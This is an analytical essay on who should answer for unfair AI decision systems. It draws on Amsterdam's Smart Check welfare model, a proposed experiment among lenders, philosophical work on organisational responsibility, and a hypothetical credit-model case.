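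The analogy with machine learning is loose in other respects. A diversity committee influences hundreds of promotions over many years, and each decision depends on people it can talk to. A fairness team often has one model, a launch date and whatever records the company has kept, and oversight cannot reveal whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Kalev and colleagues also counted people in jobs, which is easier than deciding which fairness metric matters, and a higher count does not by itself prove that promotions were fair. Finally, "responsibility" in their study means an assigned task. The study is evidence that someone should have the job of checking, but it does not address whether the company should answer for the result.

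### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications to investigate. The city gave the project much of what practitioners in interview studies ask for. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the city later put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte all approved the project.

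The Participation Council was a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to drop some inputs, such as age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the experiment altogether. The council argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

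The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, which did not include sex or nationality. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later analysed the results. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. For the first version of the model, the figures by nationality were:

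| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern from the rest, in that flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

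The city also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that their errors affected women and Dutch nationals more. Few organisations run such a test before they introduce a model.

To correct the model, the team changed the weight of each training record. It gave more weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of each group. The team did not try to correct other disparities, and the disparity between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

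From June to August 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cutoff could have reduced investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

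Chance may partly explain the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. If the model treated both alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. With higher error rates, the same relative difference would be stronger evidence of bias. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, which left the city unable to compare the two.

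The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

Amsterdam's experience counts against any claim that enough money and commitment will produce a fair model. The city had years of work, outside advice, repeated bias tests and political backing, and its model still failed the city's own test. The team may have needed another year, but no result could count against the claim if every failure is taken as proof that support was insufficient.

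Amsterdam's experience better fits the more modest claim that support helps an organisation find an unfair system and stop using it. Rotterdam, which had a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model singled out vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after the journalists had investigated it. Amsterdam found the problem in its own pilot and ended the project within months. Comparing two cities is not an experiment, and they may have differed in many other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect if Amsterdam's tests and willingness to stop had made a difference.

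Even then, it is unclear whether applicants were better off. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The city also controlled the decision to stop, as well as the money. The Participation Council had asked it to stop 20 months before it did, but could only advise.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

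Suppose several large lenders plan to give more support to every team that builds credit models, but the lenders cannot hire enough people to start everywhere at once. They could choose by lottery which teams get help this year and which wait until next year. Any differences between the two groups that appeared in the meantime would be due to the support or to chance.

The lottery could divide the teams into four equal groups. One group would get a budget for better data and protected time for testing, another would get a reviewer with the power to delay a launch, a third would get both kinds of support, and the fourth would get neither.

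Six months after each planned launch, outside testers would measure the difference in false negative rates between groups, using a method everyone had agreed on before the lottery. They would test whatever the lender was then using to make decisions, whether the new model, the old one or a loan officer, so the result would reflect it if a team cancelled an unfair model and went back to something worse. Each lender would also have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, because otherwise nobody could tell how many of them would have repaid. Some of these borrowers would default, and the losses would be one of the main costs of the study.

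The number of teams required in each half depends on how much the gap varies from team to team (σ) and on the smallest improvement worth detecting (δ). With the same 80% power and 5% significance as in the earlier hiring example, it is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If σ is six percentage points and δ is two, each half needs about 141 teams. If the gap in each team's previous model were also known, and old and new gaps had a correlation of 0.7, each half would need about 72 teams, or 144 in all. The same 144 could be used to test both kinds of support. If a two-point improvement came from refusing fewer good borrowers, a lender with 50,000 creditworthy applicants a year in the less favoured group would approve 1,000 more of them.

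The two kinds of support might also work better together, as good data and rewards did for the engineers. Detecting a combined effect of two points would take about four times as many teams. That is probably more than even a large group of lenders could supply, so researchers might have to measure the separate effects first.

Researchers should also record how many tests each team ran, what problems it reported and whether it delayed any launch, so that they can tell whether the support made decisions fairer or only increased testing. If the data budget narrowed the gaps between groups and the reviewer made no difference, lenders would have reason to spend on records before adding another approval step. Lenders that volunteered for such a study would probably care more about fairness than most, so the same support might achieve less in a company that adopted it reluctantly.

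## Who should answer for an unfair system

An experiment like that could show whether supporting teams narrows the gaps between groups, but not who owes what to a creditworthy borrower whom an unfair model refused. Someone might owe her an explanation, a new decision or money, and someone might deserve blame, but they need not be the same party. A company can compensate her for a mistake that was nobody's fault, and an engineer who hid a test result can deserve blame but be unable to compensate anyone.

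### Control, knowledge, profit and permanence

Four arguments support making the organisation answer. Each combines a claim about organisations with a claim about responsibility:

| Argument | Claim about organisations | Claim about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The organisation sets the budget, the launch date and the performance tolerance | Whoever controls the conditions that decide an outcome should answer for it |
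| Knowledge | It can combine facts that no single employee has | Whoever can discover a harm at reasonable cost should do so |
| Profit | It makes money from the system | Whoever takes the gains should bear the losses that come with them |
| Permanence | It remains after the people who built the system have left | Whoever can still repair a harm should do so |

The control argument works well when management made the decisive choice, as at the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, where executives could overrule the fair lending unit. But a company acts through people, so the same facts may support holding the executive responsible instead of the company. A manager who controls a team's budget also only partly controls the result. Better data reduced bias in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with engineers, but nobody has shown that a manager's backing reduces it.

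Suppose a lender's complaints clerk hears from several seasonal workers whom its model refused. An analyst knows that the model treats irregular income as a sign of risk, and a lawyer knows that most seasonal workers in the area belong to one ethnic group. None of them knows enough to suspect discrimination, but the lender could find out by having them share what they know. If it had to answer only for what some employee actually knew, it would benefit from keeping them from talking to each other. This knowledge argument is a good reason to give organisations a duty to look for discrimination, though the duty can't demand much of a small employer with too few applicants to detect a gap between groups.

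The argument that whoever profits from a system should answer for it does not depend on fault, so it can justify compensation but not blame. It also fits some cases badly. A city that screens welfare applicants makes no profit, yet it can treat them just as unfairly as a company can. A lender that refuses good borrowers loses the interest they would have paid. It may still have saved money by testing its system less, and the vendor that sold it the system profits either way.

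An unfair model can affect people long after its builders have moved on, but a company that is still operating can keep the records, retrain the model and trace the applicants. A start-up may go bankrupt before anyone discovers the unfairness, however, and in an older firm the present owners may have to pay for their predecessors' decisions. Asking those owners to repair the harm is easier to defend than punishing them for it.

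The company profits from the system and remains when individual employees leave, which supports making it pay for the harm and put things right. Blame requires control and knowledge, which several people inside the company usually share.

### Many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual answers, based on hierarchy or collective responsibility, distorted the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to examine each person's part.

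Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets two conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. The person's act or omission must have helped to cause it, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects many of the standard excuses that people in organisations make on both points.

One excuse for releasing an unfair model is that somebody else would have released it anyway. If a release needs one manager's signature and two managers sign, each can truthfully say that the model would have gone out without them. If this excuses one manager, it excuses both, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to produce the result.

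Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly should expect some of them to skip checks, even if he cannot predict which ones. People who say they had no choice usually had other options but disliked them.

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The practitioners placed much of the responsibility on those who set the limits of their work: legislators, employers and clients. Once a system was released, they passed responsibility on to its users and even to the machine itself, which could develop in ways nobody had planned.

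They kept some responsibility because of their expertise. One said there was always somebody "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Another said clients never raised accountability because they did not understand the algorithms well enough. So the people who knew enough to question a model felt they lacked the authority, which often lay with people who did not understand it.

Orr and Davis did not interview clients, policymakers or users, who might have passed responsibility back to practitioners. Their study is evidence of what practitioners believe, and practitioners can be wrong about what they are responsible for. In more recent interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), most participants still found it hard to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society, though one insisted that developers could not blame the data.

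### Whether a company can deserve blame

Thompson rejects the bad excuses but accepts that the faults of individuals may add up to less than the harm. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987. Almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was careless at every level, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster.

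One response is to blame the company itself. List argues that this makes sense if the company meets three conditions:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements.
- **Relevant information:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge them.
- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

A large lender could meet all three conditions. It has procedures for weighing a model's effects on applicants, it can test the model, and it can decide not to use it. A crowd of pedestrians meets none of them, so if an unforeseeable crush injures somebody, there may be nobody to blame. List uses this example to argue that a shortfall in individual blame does not prove that a group is responsible, because some harms may have no responsible party.

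List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, defend the idea that organised groups are agents in their own right, partly with the mathematics of how groups combine their members' judgements. A committee deciding whether to release a model shows why that mathematics matters. Its rule is to release the model if the fairness test was large enough and the gap is acceptable:

| | Was the test large enough? | Is the gap acceptable? | Should we release? |
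|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions separately and everyone answers honestly, each question gets a majority of yes votes and the committee releases the model, even though two of its three members oppose the release.

*Responsibility Incorporated* (Pettit, 2007) adds that blaming a company is not redundant when some of its members are also to blame, because members may have excuses that the company lacks. For example, Member 2 can say that she voted against the gap, but the company has no such excuse because it chose the voting rule and could have changed it.

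A sceptic can reply that particular people chose the rule, and that the two dissenters saw the result and could have objected. Braham and van Hees (2009) similarly argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem because, as Thompson notes, a court can fine a company or make it pay compensation whether or not the company is a moral agent. The dispute mainly affects whether the company also deserves condemnation.

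### An excuse for engineers and managers

If the company answers for everything, a manager who ignored a warning may escape blame. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson thinks this made its report a poorer guide for later officials. If investigators blamed an unfair system only on "organisational culture", their report would have the same weakness, because the next manager could not tell from it which decision to make differently.

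A company's responsibility need not replace anyone else's. Thompson objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible. For example, a lender can owe applicants compensation while its manager is also held responsible for ignoring a warning.

To deal with faults that nobody in particular caused, he also proposes that an organisation appoint people to watch over its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when they find a fault. If the release committee's voting rule kept producing decisions that most members opposed, these overseers would have to notice and act, and they would clearly be to blame if they did not.

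People who oversee the fairness of an organisation's systems need both independence and knowledge, which can conflict. They learn much of what they need to know from friendly colleagues, and friendship makes those colleagues harder to criticise.

### Fairness on the company's terms

A company that takes charge of fairness may redefine it to suit the business. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California. Most of them were formally responsible for ethics, or "owned" it in corporate language, as a colleague might own security.

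They had to bring outside criticism into companies that judged it by their own beliefs. One belief was that the industry hires the most capable people, so its engineers are the best judges of whether a product is harmful. Another was that ethical problems have technical solutions, which encouraged a search for the perfect checklist. A third was that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. One interviewee said staff would ignore an ethics process that slowed them down and added no value, because nobody required them to follow it.

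Metcalf and colleagues see two dangers in this. Procedures can make harm seem normal. At NASA, engineers and managers followed their risk rules and gradually came to accept the warning signs that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Companies also copy one another's responses to public scandals, but they rarely learn about the harmful products that others decided not to launch, so the whole industry can share blind spots.

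These are good reasons not to let a company write its own definition of fairness, but they do not show that it should escape responsibility. The company can do the work while someone else judges the result. For example, a lender can employ the people who test its models while an outside body decides whether the results are good enough.

Outside judges can still adopt the company's standards. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how this happened with US employment discrimination. Civil rights law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created policies, complaints procedures and equal opportunity offices. Judges gradually came to treat these as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

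If courts accepted a review committee as proof of fair treatment, a lender could satisfy them with a committee that never changed a model, much as some lenders already prepare documents mainly for their defence. Judges could guard against this by checking released models for gaps between groups before considering procedures. Somebody would still have to choose the metric, and companies would try to influence that choice.

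### Between supplier and customer

Many companies build AI systems from parts that others made, and each can say that someone else is responsible for the problem. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners at companies, universities and open-source projects. They trace this attitude to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each developer can ignore the details of the others.

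Developers kept passing responsibility towards the customer, but people who worked near the customer did not always accept it. One engineer, who had built a machine translation demonstration from existing open-source components, did not take full responsibility for those components or think it his job to deal with bias in the output. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who put the system into service. Yet a technical lead who worked much closer to customers, on virtual reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers and let him "turn a blind eye".

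Engineers had more influence over later uses than this attitude suggests. One team removed features that would have made it easy to turn software that finds faces into software that identifies them. Others could still have built the missing part, but with more work. Another team disliked a request to track garment workers by video and gave it so little priority that the client withdrew.

Widder and Nafus propose three remedies. Companies could keep the modules but pass along a document in which each supplier records what it knows about the system's flaws. They could strengthen the links between firms through contracts and tougher questions from customers. Or they could give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. One healthcare project did this for a patient intake form, meeting with community health workers weekly for 19 months and less often for another six.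 Few lenders would do that for every model, but adding a contract term takes little effort.

Even a careful customer may be unable to discover a fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep information confidential, they may not know of the risk themselves, and the risk may appear only when different parts work together. For example, a credit score might produce a small gap between groups at the cutoff the vendor recommends and a large one at the cutoff the lender chooses. The paper proposes that the user remain mainly responsible, but that suppliers take a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Under this approach, the vendor should say which cutoffs it tested, and the lender should test its own.

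### The case for better methods instead

A critic can accept all this and still think reorganising companies is a poor use of effort. Once somebody invents a better method, every lender can use it, including those with indifferent managers and no fairness staff. Each company has to reorganise separately, and a new owner can undo the changes within days, as happened at Twitter. Computing can also be very cheap, as Hays and colleagues found. If the standard software for building credit models searched for fairer alternatives by default, some gaps might disappear without anyone persuading a manager. By comparison, there is little evidence that management support makes released models fairer.

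This is a strong case for technical research, especially into better defaults. But a good method may still go unused. Many lenders kept using drop-one analysis although more effective searches existed. Some decisions also remain after any search, as the sociotechnical argument holds.

More importantly, the critic's point is about how to reduce unfairness, and somebody must still answer for what remains. Better methods make that responsibility easier to establish. A lender that could have narrowed its gap for a few hundred dollars has a much weaker excuse than one that would have needed a year's work.

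### One reported gap, three allocations

A hypothetical lender buys a credit model from a vendor. A month before launch, one of the lender's engineers finds that the model rejects 30% of good borrowers in one group and 20% in another. She tells her manager, who declines to delay the launch because it is one of his targets for the year. The vendor's contract does not mention fairness. In the first six months, 2,000 good borrowers from the less favoured group apply and the model rejects 600 of them, 200 more than it would have at the other group's rate.

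Responsibility could fall on individuals, on organisations, or on both with named roles:

| | Individual | Organisational | Shared, with named roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Report the gap, and go over the manager's head if he ignores it | Follow the company's procedures | Report the gap to the manager and a named reviewer |
| Manager | Answer personally for the launch | Follow the company's procedures | Give written reasons for launching, and answer for them |
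| Lender | Discipline whoever was at fault | Explain, repair and compensate | Explain, repair and compensate; give the reviewer power to delay a launch |
| Vendor | Identify any employee who hid or ignored a fault | Answer as a company for faults it should have found | Name a contact, supply results by group and help with repairs |

Holding the manager individually responsible makes his fault clear. He knew of the gap, could have delayed and chose not to. But he cannot change the lender's decisions after he leaves, and he probably cannot compensate 200 people. If blame depends on what a manager knew, other managers will have a reason to discourage fairness tests. The engineer would also have to go over his head, at some risk to her career.

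Holding the organisation responsible offers applicants more. The lender cannot tell which of the people it refused would have repaid, but it can reconsider them all with a corrected model. Whether it behaves differently next time depends partly on how much it has to pay. If delaying the launch would have cost $150,000 and a court orders $100,000 in compensation, a lender that cares only about money would launch again. Morse and colleagues point out that many discrimination laws set penalties per event, which can make automated mistakes very expensive. A penalty of $1,000 for each of the 200 borrowers would bring the total to $300,000. Even then, delaying would make financial sense only if the lender thought its chance of having to pay was more than half. The manager might still collect his bonus even if the lender had to pay.

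Under the shared allocation, the lender owes applicants the same remedies, but the manager also has to defend his decision. The engineer can take her warning to a second person, so it does not depend on the manager's reaction. The lender would have to ask the vendor for results by group before buying, and the vendor would have to supply them. If the contract does not assign responsibility, the two companies may argue about how to divide the cost, but this does not reduce what either company owes the applicants, who never signed the contract.

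This arrangement covers more of the case than the others, but it needs more people and clearer rules. A lender with six staff might have to make its chief executive the reviewer, so the review would not be independent. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, there may be nobody left who has to answer. Naming the roles helps only if each person has a distinct decision to make.

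A named reviewer could also become a "liability sponge", a borrowed phrase that Metcalf and colleagues use for somebody who absorbs the blame for an institution's failure. If she had the power to delay the launch and approved it carelessly, she should answer for that. If she could only advise, the executives who designed her job should answer for leaving the decision to a manager whose targets depended on launching.
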